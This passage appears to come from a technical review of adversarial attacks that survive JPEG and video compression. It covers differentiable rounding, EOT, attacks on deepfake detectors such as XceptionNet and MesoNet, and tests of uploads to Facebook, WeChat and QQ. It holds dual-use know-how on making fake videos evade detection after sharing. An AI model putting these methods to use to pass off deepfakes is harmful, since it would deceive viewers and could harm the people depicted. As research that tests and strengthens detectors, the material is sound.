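Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, used a cubic:

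r(x) = [x] + (x − [x])³

At x = 0.3, the approximation gives 0.027, close to the true rounded value of 0. Its derivative is 3(x − [x])², which is 0.27 at this point. The approximation is least accurate halfway between integers, where it is off by 0.125.

The cubic's derivative is zero when x is a whole number and rises to 0.75 near a halfway point. The optimiser therefore gets the strongest gradient from coefficients that a small change could make round to a different whole number, and almost none from coefficients that would round back to the same one. In photographs, most coefficients of the fine patterns are close to zero, so the cubic should steer the perturbation away from the changes that JPEG removes most reliably.

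A second approach starts from the rounding error, x − [x], which forms a sawtooth wave as x increases. A Fourier series can build any such wave out of sines, and subtracting the first K of them from x approximates rounding:

r(x) = x − Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · sin(2πkx) / (kπ), for k from 1 to K

*Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) used a series of sines to approximate rounding when training a network that recovers a camera's raw data from a JPEG. Adding terms makes the approximation closer but slower to compute. Korus and Memon (2019), in *Neural Imaging Pipelines*, also tried a series but chose a single sine, r(x) = x − sin(2πx)/(2π), because it is simpler and smoother. They aimed to help forensic analysts by training a camera's software to leave traces that survive shrinking and compression.

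The straight-through estimator rounds exactly as JPEG does in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it treats rounding as the identity function, r(x) = x, and passes a gradient of 1.

*Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) proves that treating the derivative of rounding as 1, as the straight-through estimator does, is exact for the average result if you add uniform random noise one step wide before rounding. That average is x itself, so its derivative is 1. At x = 0.3, for example, the noisy value falls anywhere between −0.2 and 0.8. It rounds to 0 with probability 0.7 and to 1 with probability 0.3, so the average is 0.3.

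The straight-through gradient matches the average effect of a small change when coefficients are spread evenly between whole numbers. It is a poor approximation for the fine detail in a photograph, where coefficients cluster around zero and usually still round to zero after a small change.

The table compares the methods at a few values of x. The Fourier row uses ten terms.

| Method | Value at x = 0.3 | Gradient at x = 0 | Gradient at x = 0.25 | Gradient at x = 0.3 |
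|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cubic | 0.027 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Fourier series | 0.022 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Single sine | 0.149 | 0 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Straight-through | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three approximations, the Fourier series comes closest to true rounding at x = 0.3, but its gradient is hard to use. The sines add ripples to the flat stretches between rounding's jumps, so the gradient switches between positive and negative as x changes. True rounding never decreases as x increases, so a negative gradient has the wrong sign, which can cause serious errors in an attack that uses only the gradient's sign.

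### Attacks through an approximate JPEG

Shin and Song placed their differentiable JPEG in front of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and computed perturbations using gradients through both. The attacks took several small gradient steps within a budget of 3/255, and any wrong label counted as a success. They then tested the perturbed images with a real JPEG encoder, so the attack had to survive actual rounding. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

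| Version used to compute the perturbation | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Uncompressed only | 0.2 | 9.5 | 30.4 | 44.2 |
| Quality 50 only | 23.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 45.9 |
| All four versions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 10.6 |

Modelling compression at quality 50 made the attack almost perfect at that quality, but the perturbation was fitted to the rounding steps used at that setting. At quality 25, the attack did no better than one that ignored compression, and it was much weaker on the uncompressed file.

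Optimising for all four versions together largely solved this. This is a small form of EOT, with a fixed list of versions instead of random draws. Shin and Song gave more weight to the versions with the smallest loss, where the attack was doing worst, instead of taking a plain average. Their loss kept growing after an attack had succeeded, so optimising a plain average could have focused on versions where the attack already worked, as in the toy example.

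The same pattern holds when the attack must force one particular wrong label. At a budget of 7/255, perturbations computed without compression succeeded on 99.2 per cent of uncompressed images but only 0.1 per cent at quality 25. Those computed for quality 25 alone succeeded on 64.5 per cent at that quality and 1.3 per cent without compression. Those computed for all four versions succeeded on 97.2 per cent of uncompressed images, only 2 percentage points below the perturbations computed without compression, and on 69.1 per cent at quality 25, slightly above those computed for that quality alone.

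These tests used only the quality factors that Shin and Song optimised for, so it isn't clear how well the combined perturbations would have worked at quality 35 or 90. The target was an object classifier, and an attacker may find fewer coarse changes to exploit in a detector that depends on faint high-frequency traces.

### How closely the copies match real JPEG

A differentiable JPEG may produce output that differs from the real codec's, or it may produce the right output but an unhelpful gradient. Reich (2023) measured both failures in *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models*.

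Earlier differentiable versions of JPEG concentrated on rounding and left out other operations. Real JPEG stores quantisation steps as whole numbers from 1 to 255 and clamps decoded pixels to between 0 and 255. At quality 1, the usual formula multiplies every entry in the standard quantisation table by 50, which raises the first from 16 to 800. A real encoder caps that entry at 255, but Shin and Song's version uses the full 800 and so compresses far more harshly.

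In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) added smooth versions of the missing steps and compared the output with that of OpenCV, a widely used image library. They measured how closely the two matched by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error. They report that their version beat the best earlier one by 3.47 decibels on average and by 9.51 decibels under strong compression.

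The larger gain applies to quality factors from 1 to 10, where photographs break up into visible blocks. At the milder settings people would accept for ordinary photographs, the older versions were already fairly close.

Reich tested the gradients by using each version to attack ResNet-50 and checking the results with real JPEG compression. The attacker always knew the exact quality factor. The figures below are averages over quality factors from 1 to 99, for an iterative attack with a budget of 3/255. The rows differ only in the substitute for rounding.

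| Substitute for rounding | Classifier's accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 66.8% |
| Fourier series | 39.5% |
| Straight line with a slope of 0.1 between jumps | 25.7% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 22.5% |
| Sigmoid | 20.3% |
| Cubic | 14.4% |

The Fourier series produced reasonably accurate images but by far the weakest attack, which Reich attributes to its ripples. The cubic was best overall, though the sigmoid did slightly better at quality factors up to 10.

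The straight-through estimator left the classifier 25.3 per cent accurate, almost the same as the straight line with a slope of 0.1. This is expected, because an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient ignores a constant factor. Reich also tried exact rounding in the forward pass with the cubic's gradient in the backward pass, which was clearly stronger. The thesis lists 7.2 per cent for this combination next to the 25.3, but elsewhere it gives 7.2 for a budget of 9/255 and 15.0 for 3/255, so the fair comparison is probably 25.3 against 15.0.

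The shape of the gradient therefore mattered more to an attacker than how accurately the approximation reproduced JPEG's output. Shin and Song's version, which lacks the steps that Reich's adds, left the classifier's accuracy at 15.1 per cent. Reich's more faithful version, with the same cubic approximation of rounding, lowered it only to 14.4 per cent. The difference was larger at the lowest quality factors, where the older version's errors are greatest.

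Not all newer work has followed this result. Fardin and colleagues (2026) use the plain straight-through estimator, and their gradient check compares it with standard JPEG, a very weak baseline. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) compared several substitutes, including the cubic and added noise, for training classifiers with a built-in JPEG step, and found that the older ones generally reduced accuracy. That ranking may not apply to attacks, because training a classifier is a different problem from finding a perturbation.

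### Noisy and misleading averages

Even with a good gradient for every transformation, averaging over a small sample can give a poor estimate of the expected gradient. Sitawarin and colleagues studied this problem in defences that apply a random series of transformations, including JPEG compression, to several copies of an image and average the classifier's outputs. EOT's sampled gradient is correct on average, but individual estimates can point in very different directions, which wastes many of the optimiser's steps.

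On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, standard EOT reduced the defended classifier's accuracy from 89.0 to 70.8 per cent. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced it to 6.3 per cent by changing the loss, reducing the noise in the gradient and using an optimiser that smooths its direction over successive steps. The standard attack alone would have made the defence look fairly strong, so a failed EOT attack is weak evidence that no perturbation can survive a given set of transformations.

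Their best loss averages the classifier's raw scores over the transformed copies, which seems to contradict the toy example, where a similar plain average failed after compression. But the defence combines many transformed copies into one decision, so a large success on some copies can partly make up for failure on others. A detector that checks a shared image usually receives only the version the platform produced, so success on an uncompressed copy it never receives doesn't help.

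Poor approximations of the transformations weakened the attack at least as much as noise did. Sitawarin and colleagues built a version of the defence from 21 transformations with exact gradients, so that they could fairly compare substitutes for those gradients. The attack left the classifier 26.1 per cent accurate with exact gradients and 41.3 per cent accurate when it treated every transformation as the identity. The attack was weakest when it used small neural networks trained to imitate each transformation, which left the classifier 65.3 per cent accurate.

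Part of the reason is that each output pixel of those networks depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not imitate a crop that moves content across an image 224 pixels wide. They had also trained on untouched images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered. Using a learned copy of an image-processing step can therefore be worse than using none, and the same risk applies to networks trained to simulate a whole platform.

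### Transformations the attacker did not sample

EOT optimises only for the distribution T. Athalye and colleagues state that it gives no guarantee for views outside T, and this is its main weakness for making perturbations that survive sharing.

A perturbation computed for one JPEG quality setting can be much less effective at another. In Shin and Song's tests, the perturbation computed for quality 50 lost nearly all its advantage at quality 25. At a budget of 9/255, perturbations computed for quality 75 alone made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label for 94.6 per cent of images at that quality, but for only 6.0 per cent at quality 50.

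The attacker may also sample the right operation but model it inaccurately. Korus and Memon found that their single-sine JPEG model at quality 50 damaged images only about as much as the standard codec does at quality 80. An attacker who took the model's quality setting at face value would therefore optimise a perturbation against much milder rounding than the standard codec applies at that setting.

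The attacker may also leave out an operation entirely. Liu and colleagues criticise an earlier attack for modelling only a social network's compression, when platforms also resize and filter images. They trained a network to imitate these other operations as well. They also note that images made with the earlier attack were much less effective if nobody uploaded them. An attacker who samples only compressed versions does nothing to preserve the effect on the original file.

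Cropping could weaken the perturbation even if the attacker models JPEG perfectly. If every sampled version places its 8 by 8 blocks in the same positions, the perturbation can come to depend on those positions. Trimming a few columns of pixels before posting the image can shift the whole grid relative to the perturbation.

Most published success rates don't measure how well a perturbation survives processing that the attacker has to guess. Athalye and colleagues tested their photographs on new transformations drawn from the distribution they had optimised for. Shin and Song tested the JPEG quality factors they had optimised for, and Reich gave the attacker the exact quality factor. All three show that optimisation works when the attacker's model of the processing is right, but their figures are probably too optimistic for a platform whose processing is unknown.

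The model doesn't have to be perfect, though, as long as the real process preserves the particular changes that the perturbation relies on. The turtle's perturbation was optimised on a crude simulation of lighting, cameras and printing, yet it survived real conditions and an unreliable printer. In the toy example, any process that spares the low-frequency change leaves the attack intact, even if the attacker never sampled that process. Two JPEG encoders with slightly different quantisation tables will often preserve much the same coarse patterns, while an unexpected blur or a new grid may not.

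An attacker who is unsure how the image will be processed can sample a wider range of transformations, but this generally requires a larger perturbation, and no perturbation can survive every transformation. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of replacing every pixel with a random value. The attacker also has to choose the range before posting the image. The platform can change its compression settings afterwards, and other people can download the file, crop it and upload it elsewhere.

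## Fake face videos after MJPEG and H.264 compression

Hussain and colleagues posted the best-known study of perturbed face videos in 2020 and presented it in January 2021 at WACV, a computer-vision conference. They used EOT to make fake videos that still fooled detectors after compression. They left compression out of the transformations they sampled, so the study tests how well a perturbation survives processing that the attacker did not model. They saved the videos in two formats, MJPEG and H.264, which affect a perturbation quite differently.

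### How the two formats compress a video

MJPEG saves each frame as a separate JPEG image. JPEG rounding therefore works the same way as it does for a still image, and changes to a perturbation in one frame don't affect the next.

H.264, a very common format for MP4 files, uses the similarity between neighbouring frames to compress video. For each block of pixels, the encoder searches an already compressed frame for a similar block to use as a prediction. It stores the offset between the two positions, called a motion vector, and compresses only the difference between the actual block and the prediction, called the residual. Some frames must be decodable on their own so that playback can start there. In those frames, the encoder predicts each block from neighbouring pixels in the same frame.

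The residual goes through much the same steps as a JPEG block. The encoder applies a transform close to the DCT to blocks of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 values, then divides each resulting coefficient by a step size and rounds. The quantisation parameter, which runs from 0 to 51, sets the step size. The step doubles with every increase of 6 in the parameter, and is 9 at parameter 23, 20 at 30 and 64 at 40. The decoder rebuilds the block by adding the rounded residual to the prediction.

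Many people set a constant rate factor (CRF) instead of a fixed quantisation parameter. CRF is a quality target on nearly the same scale, and the encoder varies the quantisation parameter around it.

### Why prediction between frames could damage a perturbation

An attacker may compute a separate perturbation for every frame. The prediction for a new frame contains what remains of the previous frame's perturbation, so the residual contains the difference between the old perturbation and the new one. If that difference is small compared with the step size, it rounds to zero and the new frame keeps the old perturbation.

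Suppose part of the picture does not move and the quantization step is 20. After compression, the previous frame has a shift of +6 in one coefficient, and the attacker shifts the same coefficient by −3 in the new frame. The residual is −9, and −9/20 rounds to zero, so the decoded new frame has a shift of +6, which is twice the intended size and has the wrong sign. If the attacker had used +6 in both frames, the residual would have been zero and the shift would have survived intact.

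Perturbations that stay the same from frame to frame and move with the face should therefore survive H.264 better. An attack that treats each frame separately doesn't enforce this consistency, but it may produce some anyway, because neighbouring frames look alike and a detector's gradients on them are probably similar. A perturbation inherited from a neighbouring frame may then fool the detector about as well as the one computed for the current frame. Only an experiment can show how much inter-frame prediction weakens the attack in practice.

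A perturbation can also change which earlier block the encoder uses for prediction. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-generated political video, analysed an encoder that picks the earlier block with the smallest average difference per pixel. If every pixel in both frames changes by at most ε, each average changes by at most 2ε, so the choice is guaranteed not to change when the best match beats the second best by more than 4ε. At ε = 1, only 5 to 11 per cent of blocks met this condition, and the median lead was between 0.15 and 0.34 levels.

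A perturbation of one level can redirect many motion vectors. This should barely affect the picture, because two blocks that match almost equally well give almost the same prediction. But it is a serious problem for detectors that use motion vectors as evidence.

### The videos and the frame detectors

Hussain and colleagues took their fakes from the test set of FaceForensics++, a research collection of manipulated face videos. Two of its four methods, DeepFakes and FaceSwap, replace one person's face with another's. The other two, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, keep the person and change the facial expression. The test set has 70 videos per method, or 29,764 frames. They used the collection's high-quality version, which had already gone through light H.264 compression before the attack.

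The two main targets, XceptionNet and MesoNet, score each frame separately. XceptionNet is a large image-classification network retrained to recognise manipulated faces, with an accuracy between 92 and 98 per cent depending on the method. MesoNet is a much smaller network, with an accuracy between 77 and 90 per cent.

In the white-box attack, the attacker perturbs the cropped face in each frame and pastes it back. The perturbation budget is 16/255, but the attack on a frame stops as soon as the detector labels it real. With EOT, the attack stops only when the detector also labels the sampled transformed copies real. The success rate is the share of frames that the detector labels real.

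| Detector | Attack | Average largest change, out of 255 | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | Plain | 1.0 | 99.85% | 58.46% |
| XceptionNet | EOT | 3.3 | 99.91% | 98.23% |
| MesoNet | Plain | 1.8 | 98.15% | 92.72% |
| MesoNet | EOT | 6.4 | 99.67% | 99.50% |

Stopping early largely explains the first row. A change of about one level was usually enough to fool XceptionNet, so the plain attack stopped after using only a sixteenth of its budget. JPEG rounds away most changes of that size. Fooling MesoNet took a change nearly twice as large, and those perturbations survived much better. Hussain and colleagues do not give the JPEG quality factor, so it is unclear how much compression the perturbations survived.

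The attack's success against XceptionNet also varied widely by manipulation method, which the average doesn't show. After MJPEG, the plain attack succeeded on about 43 per cent of DeepFakes and FaceSwap frames, 52.5 per cent of Face2Face frames and 95.1 per cent of NeuralTextures frames. XceptionNet was least accurate on NeuralTextures even before the attack. Those fakes may sit closer to its threshold, so that even a perturbation weakened by compression can push them across, or MJPEG alone may push some across. Results for the same frames compressed without a perturbation would show which explanation is right, but there are none for these two detectors.

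An attack's success rate on single frames can also differ from its success rate on whole videos. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, a follow-up by Neekhara with Dolhansky and two other Facebook AI researchers, notes that detectors usually combine the results from several frames. If XceptionNet labels 58 per cent of frames real, a majority vote may pass the video, but a rule that flags any video with at least a quarter of its frames labelled fake would probably catch it. At 98 per cent, either rule would usually let the video through.

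### Surviving a codec that the attacker never sampled

The EOT attack sampled four kinds of transformation: blur, random noise, small shifts, and shrinking followed by enlargement. All four have usable gradients, so Hussain and colleagues did not need a substitute for JPEG's rounding. The perturbations survived MJPEG even though the attack did not sample JPEG compression.

The likely reason is that these transformations destroy much the same things as JPEG does. Blur and shrinking remove fine patterns, so the optimiser must use coarse ones, where JPEG's quantisation steps are smaller. Noise makes it leave a margin for small disturbances. Shifts keep it from depending on exact pixel positions, and therefore on where the 8 by 8 blocks fall. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Hussain and colleagues did not measure how their perturbations were spread over fine and coarse patterns.

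The EOT perturbations were also more than three times as large, which accounts for part of the result. At equal distortion, EOT's advantage after MJPEG was only about 10 percentage points. The 84.96 per cent for compressed video in UC San Diego's *Deepfake Detectors can be Defeated, Computer Scientists Show for the First Time* comes from that comparison.

### H.264 at parameter 40

Hussain and colleagues also saved the EOT videos with H.264 at compression parameters 23, 30 and 40. FaceForensics++ uses 23 for its high-quality videos and 40 for its low-quality ones. At 40, the attack's success rate was still 80.39 per cent on XceptionNet and 90.50 per cent on MesoNet, with no further tuning.

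These figures are surprisingly high for such small perturbations. The largest pixel change in an EOT perturbation on XceptionNet averages 3.3 levels, which can shift a coefficient by at most about 13 in a 4 by 4 block, or 27 in an 8 by 8 block. The quantization step at parameter 40 is 64, so a coefficient at zero must move by at least 32 to round to anything else. An average perturbation should therefore have disappeared wherever the prediction was good and the residual close to zero.

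Some of the perturbation could still survive compression. Some frames had larger perturbations than the average, and some coefficients were already near the halfway point between two rounded values. In certain blocks, H.264 also pools the averages of sixteen small blocks before rounding, which helps very broad changes survive.

But compression this strong may have made the detectors miss the fakes even without the perturbation. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested 15 detectors on AI-generated videos of people, without perturbations. When the real videos came from FaceForensics++, the average AUROC fell from 68.4 on raw video to 45.4 after H.264 at CRF 40, and the best face detectors lost 25 to 40 points. On another set of videos, the average fell by only 8 points.

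Hussain and colleagues do not report how often XceptionNet and MesoNet labelled unperturbed fakes real at parameter 40, so there is no baseline to subtract from the 80.39 per cent. A fall in AUROC cannot supply one, because it does not show whether the detectors were labelling fakes real or real videos fake. The paper also does not report results for the plain attack under H.264, which would have shown how much EOT contributed. The 80.39 and 90.50 per cent are therefore best read as upper limits on what the perturbations achieved.

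### Attacks that only query the detector

In the black-box version, the attacker knows which face tracker the detector uses but doesn't know the detector's network. The attacker estimates the gradient from the probability the detector assigns to "real". Each estimate averages many pairs of noisy copies of the input, with the same random noise added to one copy and subtracted from the other. With EOT, the attack also applies a random transformation to the noisy copies.

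| Detector | Attack | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | Plain | 94.73% | 63.69% |
| XceptionNet | EOT | 96.19% | 83.94% |
| MesoNet | Plain | 85.92% | 78.18% |
| MesoNet | EOT | 86.43% | 78.33% |

EOT substantially improved the attack on XceptionNet, most of all on FaceSwap frames, where success after MJPEG rose from 23.50 to 63.26 per cent. It made almost no difference against MesoNet. The plain attack on MesoNet already used the full budget of 16 levels on average, and perturbations that large survive MJPEG fairly well. The main difficulty with MesoNet was finding a perturbation that fooled it at all.

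These perturbations are much larger than the white-box ones because estimated gradients are noisy. On XceptionNet, the largest pixel change averaged about 12 levels, with or without EOT, compared with 1 to 3 when the attacker had the exact gradient.

The plain attack needed an average of 985 queries per frame, and the EOT attack 2,153. The test videos have about 425 frames each, so perturbing a whole video takes roughly 420,000 queries without EOT and 915,000 with it. A detector's operator would have a good chance of noticing that many queries. Neekhara and colleagues point out that a service can easily block this attack by limiting queries and withholding the raw scores.

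### A detector that reads seven frames at once

The seven-frame detector that Hussain and colleagues attacked slides its filters over time as well as over the height and width of each frame. It reads face crops spaced a fifteenth of a second apart. A team from NTech Lab developed it and used it in their third-place entry in Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge. Hussain and colleagues used 200 fake videos from that competition in their attack.

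| Attack | Average largest change, out of 255 | Success, uncompressed | Success after MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white-box | 9.4 | 100.00% | 77.67% |
| EOT white-box | 15.0 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Plain black-box | 15.6 | 87.99% | 24.43% |
| EOT black-box | 15.8 | 88.21% | 51.02% |

This detector correctly flagged 91.74 per cent of unperturbed sequences, so it missed about 8 per cent without any attack. A third of the plain black-box attack's 24.43 per cent success rate could therefore be ordinary misses. Digital Trends' *Inside the rapidly escalating war between deepfakes and deepfake detectors* wrongly gives 78.33 per cent as the attack's lowest success rate. That was the average for MesoNet, and the same attack had a success rate of only 51.02 per cent against the seven-frame network after compression.

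The seven-frame network was clearly harder to fool than XceptionNet or MesoNet, but it also differed from them in design, training data and test videos. *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), a journal extension of the work, allows a closer comparison because it also covers attacks on the single-frame detector built by NTech Lab's team. On videos from the same competition, fooling that detector took an average largest change of 3.3 levels, about a third of what the seven-frame network required. Reading several frames may therefore force the attacker to make a larger change, though two detectors from one team are limited evidence.

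It did not make the network better at finding ordinary fakes. Neekhara and colleagues report that the best competition entries scored frames individually and that the winning team found no benefit in other approaches.

Hussain and colleagues also did not test the seven-frame network with H.264. They used only MJPEG, which compresses each frame separately. H.264 could disturb how a perturbation changes from frame to frame, and a network that reads several frames might be sensitive to that.

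H.264 could equally damage the evidence that such a detector relies on. In *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection*, Gu, Shao and colleagues (2026) split the brightness of small patches of the face into slow and fast changes over time and suppressed selected rates of change. This lowered the AUROC of nine video detectors, with the largest relative drop ranging from 31 to 41 per cent depending on the type of network. They name re-encoding as one of the ordinary processes that alter these rates, but their experiment used a filter, not a codec.

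### Perturbations for unknown detectors

An attacker who cannot query the detector hundreds of thousands of times can compute perturbations on a surrogate instead. The 2021 extension tested this on four detectors from the competition's three winning teams, using 100 fake and 100 real videos. Perturbations computed with the plain attack on one XceptionNet-based detector fooled the other three on only 12 to 13 per cent of attempts. With EOT, perturbations from the same detector transferred 34 to 49 per cent of the time, but they were also three times as large. The best surrogate was NTech Lab's single-frame detector, whose EOT perturbations fooled each of the others at least 72 per cent of the time.

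Face trackers crop faces slightly differently, and detectors resize the crops differently. Sampling different shifts and sizes while optimizing a perturbation therefore helps it transfer, for much the same reason that such sampling helps it survive compression.

Hussain and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, single patterns that the attacker adds to every frame of every video. At a budget of 40/255, large enough to be visible, these always fooled the detector they were made for and fooled the others between 20 and 94.5 per cent of the time. H.264's prediction should preserve an unchanging pattern best, at least while the face stays still, but both the surrogate and the universal-pattern experiments used uncompressed video. *Scalable, Energy-Efficient Optical-Neural Architecture for Multiplexed Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) also applies one perturbation to all frames, to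 test a detector that computes partly with light, and focuses on the strength of the perturbation rather than on compression.

The team kept its code private because the attack might transfer to other detectors. UC San Diego announced in 2021 that the team had declined to release the code to keep it from hostile users. Neekhara told Digital Trends that videos made with it might get past detectors that some social-media platforms were already using, and that the team was working with developers of such detectors to strengthen them.

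### Video studies since 2021

Hussain and colleagues saved their videos with standard codecs on their own machines rather than uploading them to a platform, which might also have resized the whole picture or changed the frame rate. They did not test newer codecs such as H.265 and AV1, and their detectors date from 2020 or earlier, before today's text-to-video generators.

Research on video detectors has since covered both perturbations and compression, but rarely together. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) describes a competition that compressed generated and real videos with H.264, H.265 and AV1 and applied edits such as blur and added text, but not adversarial perturbations. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) simulates sharing by compressing clips with VP9 and then H.264. The ranking of detectors on the compressed clips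 correlated only weakly (0.36) with their ranking on the originals.

*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) includes both kinds of test, but in separate experiments. It adds its perturbations to a detector's internal representation of a video, so there is no perturbed file to compress. There seem to be no published measurements of adversarial perturbations on video after H.265 or AV1 compression.

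CivicBench is the main exception for H.264. Cakiroglu and colleagues perturbed clips by at most 1, 2 or 4 levels, without allowing for later re-encoding, and tried both to make fakes look real and to make real footage look fake. They then re-encoded every clip that had fooled its detector in two ways. The first used CRF 23, the default of a common H.264 encoder. The second was a harsher simulation of a platform, which shrinks the clip to a height of 360 pixels, compresses it at CRF 28 and enlarges it again.

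One of their targets, STREAM, is a detector that analyses the compressed video data, so the attacks on it already included one round of encoding. Of the perturbations that had hidden a fake from it, 74 per cent still worked after re-encoding at CRF 23 and 45 per cent after the simulated platform. Re-encoding the same fakes at CRF 23 without a perturbation made STREAM miss 19 per cent of them, so the perturbations account for somewhat less than the 74 per cent. Attacks that made real footage look fake were more fragile, and 53 per cent of them survived at CRF 23. Re-encoding alone changed the verdict on only 1 per cent of the real clips.

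Cakiroglu and colleagues also trained their own detector, Tau-Anchor, on perturbed clips. Only about a quarter of attempts to hide a fake from it succeeded, even at 4 levels. Of those that did, 84 per cent survived re-encoding at CRF 23, but 14 per cent survived the simulated platform. The simulation shrank the picture, which seems to matter a great deal, but it also compressed more strongly, so the two effects are hard to separate.

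These survival rates are high for perturbations of 4 levels or fewer that were not designed to survive an upload. Survival may be somewhat lower in ordinary uploads, because the attacks covered only the 11 frames that the detectors read from each clip, roughly an eighth of a second apart. Frames that far apart differ more than neighbouring frames in a normal video, so the encoder predicts them less accurately and leaves more of each frame in the residual.

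Finally, Cakiroglu and colleagues let the attacker account for the simulated platform by scoring each attempted change after the clip had gone through it. With 1,000 queries per clip and at most 4 levels of change, the attack made STREAM flag 38 per cent of real clips as fake. Against Tau-Anchor, it hid none of 34 fakes and caused no false alarms beyond those from the processing alone. The attack used only the detector's scores, so an attacker with gradients through a differentiable copy of the codec might do better.

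## Real uploads to Facebook, WeChat and QQ

Unlike Hussain and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tested their perturbations on real platforms. They uploaded perturbed still images to Facebook and to the Chinese messaging services WeChat and QQ, downloaded them, and counted how many still worked.

The attacks targeted object classifiers, not deepfake detectors, and any wrong label counted as a success. Every attack was white-box, so only the platform was unknown to the attacker. Because the platforms limit uploads, the tests used 200 images on Facebook, 100 on WeChat and 50 on QQ. With 50 images, a success rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

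Liu and colleagues also started from images that the classifier labelled correctly without reporting, as a baseline, how many of these it would mislabel after an upload with no perturbation. Shin and Song's tests showed that compression alone causes some errors, and these may account for a large part of some of the lower success rates below.

### What came back from the platforms

Facebook shrinks large images, runs them through an undisclosed filter and compresses them as JPEGs. It chooses the quality factor for each image by a rule it has not disclosed. But every JPEG file contains its quantisation table, so anyone can estimate the quality factor by comparing the table in a downloaded file with the standard one.

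The usual quality factors were 92 on Facebook, 85 on QQ and 58 on WeChat. Most of the Facebook attacks used a perturbation budget of 1/255, which is too small to change a zero coefficient wherever the quantisation step exceeds 16. The table shows how many coefficient positions meet this condition with the standard luminance steps.

| Platform | Usual quality factor | Smallest and largest step | Positions, out of 64, where half a step exceeds 8 |
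|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 92 | 2 and 19 | 6 |
| QQ | 85 | 3 and 36 | 36 |
| WeChat | 58 | 8 and 102 | 50 |

Facebook was therefore much the easiest of the three for a faint perturbation to survive, at least as far as JPEG is concerned.

Even so, Facebook changed the images more than the perturbations did. In one test, for the perturbations that survived, the upload caused an average squared change of about 22, or typically 4.7 levels per pixel value. The perturbations had changed no value by more than 1 level. Most of Facebook's changes must have been in directions that barely affected the classifier's output.

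### A learned copy of the platform

To optimise a perturbation for an upload, the attacker needs a gradient through everything the platform does to the image, including the unknown filter. *Towards compression-resistant privacy-preserving photo sharing on social networks* (2020) proposed training a network, ComModel, on pairs of original and returned images to predict the returned version from the original. ComModel is differentiable, so the attacker can place it between the image and the classifier and compute gradients through both.

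This is the earlier attack that Liu and colleagues criticised for modelling only compression. Their own simulator divides the task in two. A network N predicts how the platform changes the image before compression, and a differentiable JPEG layer J then compresses the result at the platform's usual quality factor, q:

G(x) = J( x + N(x), q )

The JPEG layer uses Shin and Song's cubic substitute for rounding. The network does not have to learn JPEG from examples because the format is public, and JPEG's block patterns are hard for a network to imitate.

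Against the classifier ResNet-50, plain PGD succeeded on 43.5 per cent of images after upload to Facebook. Using a simulator without a JPEG layer raised the success rate to 60.5 per cent, and including the JPEG layer raised it to 88.5 per cent.

The simulator was most accurate for Facebook and least accurate for WeChat. Its predictions of the change made by an upload had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40.6 decibels for Facebook, 37.9 for QQ and 33.1 for WeChat. The average squared error was 7 on Facebook but 206 on WeChat. If the WeChat errors had been similar from image to image, an average of 206 would have given a ratio of about 25 decibels, so the simulator must have predicted some WeChat images far worse than others. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between platforms to Facebook's milder processing, which is easier to imitate.

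### Keeping the effect with and without an upload

An attacker may not know whether anyone will share the image before a model examines it. Liu and colleagues therefore maximised a joint loss:

λ · L(f(x′), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(G(x′)), y)

The first term measures the classifier's error on the unaltered file and the second its error on the simulated upload. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary attack. Like Shin and Song's combined attack, this method is a small-scale form of EOT.

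Raising λ generally improved success before upload but reduced it afterwards, and Liu and colleagues recommend a fairly small value. This agrees with the earlier toy example, where an uncapped loss also needed most of the weight on the compressed copy.

The table gives attack success rates on Facebook, in per cent, against the classifier VGG-19. The PGD attacks have a budget of 1/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

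| What the attacker modelled | PGD, before upload | PGD, after upload | Carlini-Wagner, before upload | Carlini-Wagner, after upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0 | 45.0 | 100 | 12.0 |
| JPEG alone, using Shin and Song's method | 68.5 | 89.5 | 14.5 | 65.0 |
| Facebook, using ComModel | 85.5 | 64.5 | 31.0 | 21.5 |
| Facebook and the unaltered file, using the new simulator | 99.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 70.0 |

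Plain PGD lost more than half of its successes after upload, while the simulator-trained version lost very few. But an attacker who modelled only JPEG still had a success rate of 89.5 per cent after upload, just 3.5 points (seven images out of 200) below the simulator-trained version. For this attack on Facebook, the learned part of the simulator seems to have added little to ordinary JPEG modelling.

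The joint loss probably explains most of the larger difference before upload. The attacks that modelled only JPEG or only ComModel's output had no loss term for the unaltered file, so they were not optimised to work on it. Liu and colleagues did not test the joint loss with plain JPEG modelling, which would have separated its effect from ComModel's.

Judging a simulator by how closely it predicts pixels can be misleading. On Facebook, ComModel had a lower average squared error than JPEG modelling alone (8.3 versus 9.9), but its PGD perturbations survived much less often. Reich's tests of differentiable JPEG gave a similar result.

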